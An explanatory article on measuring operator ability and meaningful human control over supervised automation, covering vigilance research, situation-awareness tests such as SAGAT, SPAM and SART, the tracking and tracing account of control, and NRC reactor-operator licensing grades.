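# Measuring operator ability and meaningful human control over supervised autonomous systems

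## What has to be measured when a person supervises a machine

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Drivers do this in cars that steer and brake themselves, control-room workers do it in nuclear power stations, and office workers now do it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of tasks for a user. Safety depends partly on this person, the operator, who rarely has to act. Regulators, employers and researchers therefore need a way to judge whether the operator can notice a failure, understand it and act in time. Some also ask more broadly whether the system as a whole acts in line with human purposes, and whether anyone can be held responsible for what it does. Philosophers and engineers discuss these questions under the name of meaningful human control.

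### From acting to watching

A worker in a chemical plant might hold a tank at a set temperature by opening and closing a steam valve. She watches the gauge because her next movement depends on it, and over the years she learns how the tank behaves. Then the plant installs an automatic controller that moves the valve more accurately than she did, and her job becomes watching the gauge in case the controller fails. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, in 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described this change as a shift from active to supervisory control.

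People are poor at watching for long. During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay, and the longer they watched, the more signals they missed, despite good training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists have since found this "vigilance decrement" in many tasks. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of the research, Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had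 no effect.

The cause of a missed signal is less settled, and an evaluator cannot identify it from a count of misses alone. The observer may have lost sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell signals from background, or may simply want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates these explanations by using false alarms as well as correct detections, because an observer who has only grown more cautious reports fewer of both. Two studies published in 1963 applied the theory and reached opposite conclusions. One attributed the problem to caution and the other to a loss of sensitivity, and *The vigilance decrement* does not treat the question as settled. The observer may also have looked away or been thinking about something else, which can look like a mixture of the other two causes in the data.

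The half hour does not apply to every task. The National Research Council chapter describes an experiment with three displays in which the decline began with the first signal. It also describes experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which there was little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed signals throughout.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, went further than Mackworth's figures. She wrote that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and concluded that automatic alarms must do the basic monitoring. She also asked who notices when the alarm fails. She drew on other people's studies, with process plants as her main case, and the more lasting part of her paper concerns what happens after the alarm sounds. Manual skill decays without use. If our worker takes over the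 valve after two years of watching, she may overcorrect and set the temperature swinging, and then she cannot easily tell whether the gauge shows a fault in the plant or the effect of her own clumsiness. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

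Operators tend to take back control from the automation (a takeover) when something is already wrong, so the task calls for more skill than usual from someone who has had less practice than usual. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Ability, state and relation

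An evaluator who visits the plant could score several things and easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

One thing to measure is the worker's ability, meaning the skills and knowledge she brings to the shift. For example, she may need to steady the temperature by hand and know what a stuck valve does to the tank. Ability changes slowly, over months and years, so an examiner can test it before the shift, away from the plant.

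A worker's state can change within seconds. The relevant part of that state is usually called situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. At level 1, the worker sees that the gauge reads 92 degrees and that the valve is open. At level 2, she understands that the controller should have closed the valve at 90, so the valve has probably stuck. At level 3, she foresees that the tank will boil in a few minutes unless she shuts off the steam elsewhere. Someone can read every dial correctly and stop at level 1, and even a very able worker may not reach level 1 if she is distracted. To measure awareness when it matters, researchers have to test it during the task, for instance by freezing a simulation and asking questions.

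Meaningful human control is a property of the relation between people and a system that includes the controller and its alarms, its programmers, the plant's managers and the rules they work under. The worker's scores are therefore not enough to establish whether it exists. She may be skilled and alert but have no way to shut off the steam because of the plant's design. Meaningful human control may also exist when no operator is watching the machine, if the machine does what people want for reasons they would endorse and someone is ready to answer for the result.

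### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was a central theme in United Nations talks on such weapons. Article 36 wanted people, rather than computers, to keep control of decisions about lethal force and to bear moral responsibility for them. Many governments could agree to that, partly because nobody had said exactly what it required. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition.

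In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to base an account of meaningful human control on the theory of moral responsibility. They argued that a person needs more than presence and a causal effect to have such control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has both, but has too little information and too few options to control anything that matters morally. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Agoraphobia can prevent someone from meeting the first condition, because he may see that he ought to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to do it. Brainwashing prevents someone from meeting the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism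 through which people act, so they apply both conditions to it.

Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including their intentions, plans, norms and values. If those reasons or the morally important facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently too. For example, an image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it was detecting the snow behind the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A clean record therefore does not establish tracking, and an evaluator has to vary the circumstances to test for it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but stays put when only the humidity changes.

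Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) add in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* that this understanding includes practical skill as well as theoretical knowledge. The operator's ability is therefore relevant to control, though someone other than the operator can meet this requirement.

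Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the tank is empty for cleaning, and the controller opens the steam valve because the tank is cold, while a cleaner is inside. Everyone would want the heat off, but tracking fails because the controller has no sensor or switch that would let it respond to that wish. Tracing still holds, since the engineer who chose the controller knows of this limitation and accepts that she would be responsible for any injury.

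Now suppose the plant fits a switch to the hatch, and the controller heats and stops heating just as people want. Its programmers know that it would misjudge certain liquids but consider its use the managers' responsibility. The managers accept that responsibility but believe the controller can handle any liquid. The controller tracks people's reasons in its present work, but tracing fails because nobody both understands its limits and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overrate it.

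The reasons a system should track need not be its operator's. An automated car, for example, should follow traffic law even when its driver would rather it did not. Engineers can also improve tracking without changing the machine, for example by giving automated cars a separate lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Control does not make a system good, since on this account a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is clearly to blame.

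When nobody is plainly to blame, there may be a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and colleagues define this as a situation in which automation makes it difficult or impossible to attribute responsibility to any human. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) defines it more narrowly, as one in which no moral agent is responsible. If someone is responsible but investigators cannot work out who, there is a gap only under the broader definition. The Delft group also distinguishes between having nobody to blame and having nobody who can explain the system's behaviour, whether as a private person or as a public official answering to a forum. A further kind of gap, which exists before any accident, arises when people with a duty to prevent harm are unable to carry it out. Some philosophers deny that AI creates such gaps, or that they are new.

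Santoni de Sio and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree and say that fixing the degree needed for moral responsibility is beyond the scope of the theory. The earlier paper requires "sufficient" responsiveness and leaves the amount to context, so a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to a person's distress than one in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers little concrete guidance. An evaluator may therefore be able to use a measure built on tracking and tracing to show that one arrangement has more control than another, but someone still has to choose the pass mark and defend it.

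### Levels, scales and combined scores

Many of the measures concern cars, whose automation is usually described using levels from 0 to 5 defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Up to level 2, the human is still driving and must supervise constantly. At level 2, called partial driving automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must take over when alerted. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on the person as a fallback, but level 4 works only within set conditions, while level 5 works everywhere. The levels describe how the work is divided between the person and the car, but do not measure how well a given driver does their share.

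They are also an example of an ordinal scale, whose numbers give an order but not equal distances. Level 4 is more automated than level 2, but not twice as automated. Most rating scales are ordinal, including the six-point scale on which the Delft researchers score tracing, which makes arithmetic on them risky. Suppose one driver gets 1 for awareness and 5 for knowledge, and another gets 3 for both. Both drivers average 3. But if only the order counts, the evaluator could just as well have numbered the six grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The same ratings would then average 4.5 for the first driver and 3 for the second.

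Evaluators still have to reach a verdict from several aspect scores, each for one component of ability or control. Suppose an operator scores 6 for skill, 5 for knowledge and 1 for awareness. Under a total-score rule, the evaluator adds or averages the scores, so the high ones make up for the low one and this operator averages 4. Under a floor rule, every aspect must reach a set minimum, so this operator fails if the minimum is 2. Under a lowest-score rule, the overall result is the lowest aspect score, which here is 1.

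## Situation awareness tested by freezing a simulation

In 1987 Endsley, then at the aircraft maker Northrop, described the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The evaluator runs the task in a simulator, freezes it without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what is happening. The simulator's records supply most of the correct answers. The technique was meant to avoid the problems of questioning the operator after a shift or while she works. After the shift, she knows how things turned out and may have forgotten what she misunderstood earlier. Questions during the work give her an extra task and may draw her attention to whatever they mention.

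Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for fighter pilots, and researchers have since used it in nuclear control rooms, air traffic control and hospitals. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, identifies at least 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most with little supporting evidence. The most extensive evidence of validity is for tests that ask the operator factual questions, particularly SAGAT.

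### From goals to questions

Much of the work is writing the questions. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, then breaks each goal down into the decisions it involves and the information needed to make each decision.

Suppose an operator supervises four survey drones. One of her goals is to get every drone home, so she has to decide when to recall each one. She needs to know each drone's battery charge and distance from base (perception), whether the charge will cover the flight back against today's wind (comprehension), and which drone will run down to its reserve first (projection). A second goal, keeping the drones apart, adds other requirements, such as knowing each drone's altitude and whether two routes are about to cross.

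Each requirement then becomes a question with a checkable answer, such as "Which drone will reach its reserve first?" rather than "Are you keeping an eye on the batteries?" In Endsley's fighter version, the pilot marked a given aircraft's altitude on a scale shown on a screen. A scale or a list of options also makes recall easier than a blank page would.

The questions have to cover the whole job, because people soon learn what the test is about. If the evaluator asks only about batteries, operators will watch the batteries and neglect the altitudes. Endsley (1994), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, gives an example from her own work, in which a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of altitude but reduced their awareness of range and bearing. A test that asked only about altitude would have shown only the improvement. The word "global" in the method's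 name refers to this breadth of questions, not to a single overall score.

### Freezing, asking and scoring

Participants first practise with a few freezes, usually three to five, until they are comfortable with the questions. In the test, the evaluator freezes the simulation at random moments, because participants notice a pattern, such as a freeze after every alarm, and prepare for it. Endsley's informal rule is to have no freezes in the first three to five minutes, so that participants can build up a picture of the situation, and to keep freezes at least a minute apart.

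When the simulation stops, the screens go blank and nobody may talk. The questions appear in random order, and if there are too many for one stop, the computer selects some at random. Endsley tells participants to guess if they are unsure, since experienced operators act on informed guesses in real work too. The simulation resumes after a fixed time, whether or not participants have finished.

The evaluator then compares each answer with the true state at the moment of the freeze and marks it right if it falls within a tolerance, for example within 10 miles per hour of the actual speed. A question that the operator saw but did not answer counts as wrong. For comprehension and projection, the computer may hold no correct answer, in which case an expert who can see everything has to supply one. In one of her early experiments, Endsley asked 26 questions but could score only ten against the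 simulator's data, all of them about concrete facts such as heading, fuel and altitude. Eleven of the others lacked the necessary records, and five required someone's judgement.

### What a total can hide

Suppose the drone operator correctly answers 4 of 5 perception questions, 2 of 3 comprehension questions and 0 of 2 projection questions. She scores 60 percent overall, but she failed to anticipate what would happen next. A colleague who gets 3 of 5, 1 of 3 and 2 of 2 also scores 60 percent, but his difficulty is with reading and interpreting the displays. A display that shows how long each battery will last might help the first operator but would do little for the second.

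The total also depends on how many questions the analyst wrote for each level. Perception has five here and projection two, so perception counts two and a half times as much. Averaging the three levels instead (80, 67 and 0 percent) still gives her 49 percent. She fails under a floor rule that requires at least 50 percent at each level, and she gets 0 under a lowest-score rule.

Endsley's instructions avoid the problem by having the evaluator count how often participants were right about each element of the situation, separately for each display or other condition under test. Awareness of one element can rise while awareness of another falls, as with the three-dimensional display, and the two changes may cancel out in a combined score.

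But one freeze is far too little evidence to judge the drone operator. Someone who can answer projection questions correctly half the time will still miss two in a row a quarter of the time. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per question for each design are enough to compare designs when the same people try all of them. If the operator got 30 projection questions wrong in a row, the evaluator could be fairly confident that her true success rate was below 10 percent.

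Even with good estimates of awareness, an evaluator still has to decide how much is enough, and Endsley acknowledged in 1994 that no standard for this existed. In her view, awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the amount an operator needs depends on how much risk of error people will accept. She suggested setting any standard separately for each component and for different phases of the task. Buyers still demand awareness in general terms. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, observe that systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve it, although testers have no single standard way to quantify it. SAGAT is therefore better suited to comparing displays than to deciding whether a particular person is fit to supervise.

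### Memory and interruption

Critics have long suspected that SAGAT tests memory as much as awareness, since the operator has to answer with the screens blank. Endsley examined this with 12 former military fighter pilots in Northrop's simulator. They flew in two groups of six, with two aircraft against four, and she froze each of 15 trials once. All six pilots then answered the 26 questions in random order, so one might reach the altitude question within seconds and another only after several minutes. For the ten questions she could score, with about 90 answers each, error did not rise significantly with delay over five or six minutes. In laboratory memory tests, by comparison, people forget meaningless words in about 30 seconds.

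The result is evidence against steady forgetting, but it doesn't rule out forgetting in the first moment after the screens went blank, because anything lost then would be missing from both early and late answers. The pilots were also experts recalling facts that mattered to their survival in the simulated battle, and they did nothing but answer questions during the freeze. Endsley warned that a delay or another task before the questions might interfere with recall.

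A second worry is that the freeze changes the behaviour it interrupts. To test this, Endsley had 25 former fighter pilots fly 120 trials in five teams, with some pilots serving in more than one team. Thirty trials ran without a stop, and the rest had one, two or three stops, each lasting half a minute, one minute or two minutes. She counted how many aircraft each side lost and found no significant difference between interrupted and uninterrupted trials. Neither the number nor the length of the stops had a significant effect. Some pilots resumed in the middle of a sentence, and many could not remember afterwards whether their trial had been stopped.

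Even the expectation of a freeze might make people study their displays harder than usual. Endsley later had six former fighter pilots fly 90 trials against computer-controlled opponents. The pilots knew that a third of the trials would have no freeze and that any of the others might have one. Half of those others did. Again there was no significant difference in kills or losses.

These experiments are reassuring, but they rely on an insensitive measure, the outcome of a battle. In the same 1994 chapter, Endsley argues against inferring awareness from this outcome, because tactics, workload and poor decisions also affect it and can hide a real change in awareness. They could just as easily hide a disturbance caused by the freezes. The largest of the four test statistics for the number and length of freezes was 2.16, and significance required about 2.7, so a modest effect is hard to exclude.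 Endsley calls for more tests and recommends running some trials without freezes whenever performance is also of interest.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic controllers, responds to both worries by leaving the screens on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting. She accepts it when she has a moment and answers while the task continues, with her displays in view. The main score is how quickly she answers. An operator who doesn't remember an aircraft's altitude but knows exactly where to look will answer sooner than one who has to search. The delay before she accepts the question roughly indicates how busy she is.

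SPAM therefore measures how readily an operator can get information, whereas SAGAT measures what she can report without her displays. For a controller with a reliable screen, SPAM's measure may be closer to what the job demands. But she can also answer slowly because she is dealing with an aircraft, and a question about two particular aircraft may alert her to a conflict she had missed.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM using more than 200 studies. The two methods predicted performance about equally well. SAGAT detected differences between test conditions in more than nine out of ten studies, and SPAM in roughly two-thirds. The review also found that SPAM interfered with the task in a substantial minority of cases, and it found little support for the usual complaints about SAGAT's intrusiveness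 and reliance on memory.

That is a strong result for SAGAT, though it comes from the method's inventor. The high rate of detected differences is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the studies had a real difference to detect, and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published.

### Ratings, eye movements and takeover times

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, asks operators to rate themselves. Taylor and Selcon (1994), in *Situation in Mind*, explain that it grew out of interviews at the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, where aircrew described examples of good and poor awareness. Their answers fell into three groups: the demands of the situation on attention, the attention they had available, and their understanding. Taylor and Selcon proposed combining the ratings like this:

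SA = U − (D − S)

Here U is understanding, D is demand and S is the supply of attention. Suppose an operator rates each from 1 to 7 and gives 5 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply. Her score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If she rates demand at 2 on a quiet day and her other ratings stay the same, her score rises to 5 − (2 − 4) = 7, although she reports understanding the situation no better. Taylor and Selcon offered the formula as a working hypothesis and said that researchers still had to establish whether a single number made sense.

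A more basic difficulty is that an operator cannot rate what she does not know she is missing. If two people have overlooked the same drone, the one with fewer doubts will give herself the higher score. Endsley suspects that self-ratings mostly measure confidence. She also cites a reanalysis of a missile trial in which pilots' ratings after each mission were highly correlated with how well the mission had gone, so a lucky pilot might have rated his awareness as good.

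*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies comparing SART with factual questions found no significant correlation between them. The review drew all of this evidence from an earlier paper by Endsley, so the evidence is less independent than it may look. SART remains popular because it is cheap and researchers can use it after real work as well as after a simulation. It is a reasonable way to find out how an operator felt about the situation, which may affect whether she asks for help.

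Gaze tracking requires no questions. A camera can record where the operator looks, for how long and in what order, throughout the task. If she never looked at the fourth drone's battery gauge, she probably did not know its charge, unless she learned it from an alarm or a colleague. Looking at the gauge is weaker evidence that she knew the charge, because people can look at a gauge while thinking about something else. People can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without turning their eyes. Gaze data is therefore mainly evidence of perception. It might show that an operator keeps returning to one display, but not whether she has understood it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, set out to compare such indirect measures with SAGAT, SPAM and SART because it was unclear which indirect measures could replace direct questions.

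Research on automated cars often measures takeover time, usually the time from the car's takeover request until the driver resumes control. It is easy to record and obviously relevant to safety. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites a range of 2 to 26 seconds from a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26. Calvert and colleagues use the range to argue that a driver may be unable to exercise the control that the manufacturer and the law expect of them.

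Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency transitions in a driving simulator, so some of the slower drivers may have taken their time, and a driver facing a crash would not necessarily need 26 seconds. But with times this spread out, an average is little help to a designer who has to choose a warning time that works for nearly everyone.

Takeover time also combines the time a driver needs to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening and put their hands on the wheel, so a slow result does not show which step caused the delay. A driver can also grab the wheel within 2 seconds and steer into a car they have not seen, so a fast result does not guarantee awareness. To assess awareness, an evaluator has to look at what the driver did next or ask the driver about the situation.

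### Whether situation awareness explains anything

All these methods assume that situation awareness exists. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel disputed this in 2004. They described situation awareness as a folk model, an everyday notion that looks like a scientific explanation but only replaces one label with another. Suppose an investigator says that a pilot flew into a hill because he had lost situation awareness, and her only reason for thinking he had lost it is that he flew into the hill. No evidence could disprove this explanation, and an airline could not use it to decide what to change.

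Taylor and Selcon had noticed related circular reasoning in the measurement of awareness. Researchers assume that awareness involves memory, so they measure it by the accuracy of recall and then treat good recall as a sign of good awareness. This objection applies quite directly to SAGAT.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 with a defense of the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three separately from performance and make falsifiable predictions about them. Awareness is also different from the decision that follows it. Our drone operator may know that a battery is failing and still choose badly, or she may be unaware of it and save the drone by luck when she recalls it for another reason.

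This is a good answer to the case of the pilot and the hill if someone measured awareness before the outcome. SAGAT records the operator's answers before anyone knows how the trial will end, so the evaluator can check whether people who scored badly went on to make more mistakes, and might find that they did not. According to *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024, awareness has a moderate positive association with task performance. The defenders would expect roughly this result if awareness and performance are related but distinct. These studies do not support an accident report that infers lost awareness from the crash itself.

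The reply is less effective against the objection about what the test should include. A SAGAT score compares the operator's picture of the situation with a list of facts that an analyst and some experts considered important. If a skilled operator ignores one of those facts because the display will remind her, she loses marks even though her approach is sensible. Some researchers therefore treat awareness as spread across people, tools and displays. On that view, a team might handle a situation well even if no member could pass the test alone. An evaluator can still use SAGAT for the narrower purpose of finding out what an individual operator would know if she had to act without looking anything up.

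### Remote operators of vehicles

Situation awareness is a particular concern for remote operators of driverless vehicles. They cannot feel the vehicle brake or hear the traffic around it, and they may join a situation already under way and may have several vehicles to think about. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people helped automated vehicles past road works, handling up to four requests at once. The study compared ways of giving the vehicle instructions, such as planning its path or setting waypoints. For each request, an operator has to work out where the vehicle is and why it has stopped, much as Bainbridge's plant workers needed time to get the feel of the process before a shift.

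In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), participants monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards, receiving information by sight, by touch or by both. Touch alone and touch with sight each produced significantly higher awareness than sight alone. Neither increased workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. This is useful for control room design because a signal through the seat or the controls can reach an operator who is looking at another screen.

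However, Wang and colleagues measured awareness with SART. SART's attention-supply part is based on what aircrew said about arousal and concentration, and a signal that operators can feel may well make them more alert. Their scores could then rise even if they knew no more about the hazard. They might also have felt more confident because they trusted the signal to warn them. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could freeze the same task and ask which vehicle was in danger, from what, and what would happen next if nobody intervened.

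*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes an experiment that gave this kind of test to 66 people working with several unmanned ground vehicles. The simulation paused five times in each of two trials, and participants answered one question about each vehicle at each level of awareness. This gave ten answers per level for each vehicle, enough to show whether a person was following one vehicle closely but had lost track of another. Participants were about 24 years old on average and had average knowledge of driving, so their scores may not carry over to professional remote operators, who would have more practice but might also spend whole shifts with little happening.

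## Licensing tests for reactor operators and drivers

A licensing authority has to decide whether a particular person is fit to supervise, and a SAGAT score is not enough to decide this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this decision for operators of American power reactors. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test. In the operating test, they carry out a series of separate tasks, known as the walkthrough, and work as part of a crew in a control-room simulator while things go wrong. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021), better known as NUREG-1021, contains the grading rules. Revision 12 was the latest listed on the NRC's NUREG-1021 web page in April 2025.

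### From mistakes to grades

In the simulator, examiners grade a candidate reactor operator on each of four competencies: interpreting and diagnosing events, following procedures and technical specifications (the plant's binding operating limits), operating the controls, and communicating with the crew. Each competency has three rating factors. For diagnosis, the examiner judges whether the candidate recognised abnormal trends promptly, interpreted the plant's condition correctly and dealt with alarms in order of importance. The first two factors roughly match the perception and comprehension levels of situation awareness. None of the three directly tests whether the candidate can predict what will happen next, although a candidate who anticipates trouble is more likely to act in time.

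Every factor starts at 3 points, and the examiner deducts points for "performance deficiencies", which are actions, omissions or statements that fall short of an established standard, such as a plant procedure. The candidate loses 1 point for an ordinary deficiency and 2 for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable automatic shutdown or an unplanned power change of more than 10 percent of the reactor's rated power. Failing a critical task loses 3 points. The NRC is more lenient about communication. The first deficiency in each communication factor loses no points, the second lowers the score to 2, and the fourth lowers it to 1, the minimum.

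The examiner then multiplies each score by a weight of 0.33 or 0.34 and adds the results to get a competency grade between 0 and 3. To pass, a candidate normally needs more than 1.8 in every competency.

Suppose the automatic water-level control fails in a simulated plant. The candidate takes over by hand too late and the reactor shuts down automatically, so he loses 2 points for manual control. He also loses 1 point for handling the controls, because he turned the wrong switch earlier, and 1 point for understanding the system, because he didn't know that a certain pump starts automatically. He missed a slow trend on a gauge too, but he followed every procedure, and he loses no points for his one muddled message.

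| Competency | Factor scores | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and diagnosing | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |
| Procedures and technical specifications | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Operating the controls | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| Communication | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

His grade for the controls is 0.34 × 2 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.33 × 1 = 1.67, so he fails. If the NRC averaged his four grades, he would get about 2.6 out of 3 and pass comfortably. Instead, the NRC requires a minimum grade in each competency, though it adds up weighted scores within a competency. If the candidate had known about the pump, he would have scored 3 for understanding and 2.00 for the competency, and he would have passed despite the same late takeover.

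Because the three weights are nearly equal, the rule amounts to counting points. A candidate who keeps 6 of the 9 points in a competency scores at least 1.98, and one who keeps 5 scores at most 1.68. A candidate can therefore lose at most three points in each competency and still pass.

If the examiner had no chance to observe one of the factors, perhaps because the simulator malfunctioned, the other two count for half each. A candidate with scores of 3, 3 and 0 passes the competency, but if the examiner never observed one of the factors that would have scored 3, the remaining 3 and 0 average 1.5 and he fails for the same mistake. If more than one factor in a competency is missing, or more than two overall, the examiner has to ask the NRC's licensing office whether the test can support a decision.

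Senior reactor operators, who direct the crew, are graded on six competencies, including directing operations. For them, some of the weights differ more. Understanding the plant and diagnosing its condition each count for 0.30 of the diagnosis grade, while noticing alarms and collecting information each count for 0.20. The NRC in effect treats a senior operator's misdiagnosis as 1.5 times as bad as a missed alarm, which seems sensible, though the exact ratio is a matter of judgment.

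A candidate who performs an activity without a recorded mistake gets a 3, the full mark. A 3 for diagnosis doesn't prove that the candidate understood the failure, because he may have gone along with a colleague who did. The NRC lists reliance on another crew member's knowledge as an example of poor understanding, but the examiner has to notice it to mark the candidate down.

### Critical tasks and other exceptions

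A critical task is one so important to safety that examiners agree beforehand what counts as failing it. Failure can be hard to define. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. The instruction has no lower limit, so an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. Examiners evidently had questions about the method, since NRC staff added five questions and answers on critical tasks to their guidance in October 2022, after its first several months of use.

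Examiners can also designate a critical task after the scenario. If a candidate's mistakes put the simulated plant into a general emergency, the most serious of the NRC's four emergency classes, those mistakes count as a critical failure even though the examiners had not planned for them.

Failing one critical task reduces a factor to 0 but does not by itself fail the candidate. A candidate with full marks for the other two factors keeps 6 points and passes that competency, but one more error there would fail him. The NRC rates the whole simulator test unsatisfactory if a candidate fails two critical tasks, even if they fall in different competencies and every grade stays above the 1.8 minimum.

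The test also needs a limit on critical failures because three ordinary errors in the same factor reduce its score to 0, just as failing a critical task does. A candidate who mishandles three minor controls could therefore get the same grade as one who fails to start a vital pump. The limit distinguishes between them only if the second candidate fails another critical task.

A candidate also loses points for mistakes that a colleague corrects. If he reaches for the wrong switch and the operator beside him stops him, the examiners work out what would have happened if he hadn't been stopped and grade him on that. This makes sense for an individual licence, since a future colleague may be less alert. But he gets no credit for belonging to a crew that catches errors, and some researchers think awareness in a control room works through crew members catching each other's errors.

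As an exception, a communication grade above 1.0 but no higher than 1.8 is acceptable if every other competency has at least 2.0. Since no communication factor can fall below 1, a candidate whose other grades are that good can only fail on communication by scoring 1 for all three factors, which takes at least 12 deficiencies. A candidate who needs this exception and scores 0 for diagnosing and 3 for the two other diagnosis factors gets 1.98 for diagnosis and fails. If the 0 is for recognising trends instead, the grade is 2.01 and the candidate passes. The results differ only because diagnosing received the extra hundredth that makes the weights add up to 1, and it's hard to believe that anyone intended this.

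In the walkthrough, a reactor operator must complete at least 12 of 15 tasks satisfactorily, including at least 2 of the 4 administrative tasks. An operator who completes all 11 system tasks but only 1 administrative task fails, despite meeting the overall mark of 80 percent.

An examiner may recommend failing a candidate who passes under the scoring rules but made a mistake with serious safety consequences. She may also recommend passing a candidate who fails under them because of several mistakes that had little or no effect on safety. In both cases she must justify the recommendation thoroughly, and the regional office needs written agreement from the NRC's licensing office before it acts. This discretion makes up for some of the crudeness of the points, but it relies on the examiner's judgement in the cases where candidates are most likely to object.

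### The examiner's written evidence

Examiners must write down every deficiency, including those for which they deduct no points. If a deficiency contributed to a failure, they describe the task, what the candidate did wrong, what he should have done, the knowledge or ability he lacked, and the actual or possible consequences. They also cite the plant document that sets the standard and the part of the federal regulations that he failed to satisfy. Where possible, they attach printouts or charts from the simulator. A brief note is enough for a deficiency that did not contribute to a failure.

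In the example above, the printout would show when the water level began to fall and when the candidate took control, but not why he was late. He might have understood the problem and fumbled the controls, or he might not have realised that the automatic system had failed. The NRC normally treats a delay as poor handling of the controls. To mark it as poor understanding, the examiner needs evidence, such as a wrong answer to a follow-up question. The NRC also warns examiners not to expect instant and unwavering understanding, because a good operator may pause to check what is happening before acting.

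The follow-up question resembles a SAGAT question, but examiners usually ask it only after seeing a possible mistake. It therefore helps to explain a failure but does little to reveal ignorance in a candidate who happened to do the right thing. In the walkthrough, however, an examiner may fail a candidate on a task he completed if his answers show severely deficient understanding.

A second person, normally the chief examiner, reviews the evidence and makes the final recommendation. The first examiner cannot sign as both examiner and reviewer. This review protects candidates from a hasty or unsupported failure, but it protects less well against an undeserved pass because the reviewer cannot assess a mistake that nobody wrote down.

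European aviation relies even more heavily on observation in NOTECHS, a scheme that a group of European research institutes developed in the late 1990s to rate the non-technical skills of airline pilots. Its four categories are cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision making. An instructor rates a pilot from very poor to very good, based only on behaviour she can see or hear. For situation awareness, she might note that the pilot reported a change in an aircraft system or discussed what to do if the weather worsened, and infer that he was aware of these things. Unlike SAGAT, NOTECHS can be used on an ordinary flight without interrupting it. However, the instructor may underrate a quiet pilot who knows exactly what is going on, or overrate a talkative one who recites what she wants to hear.

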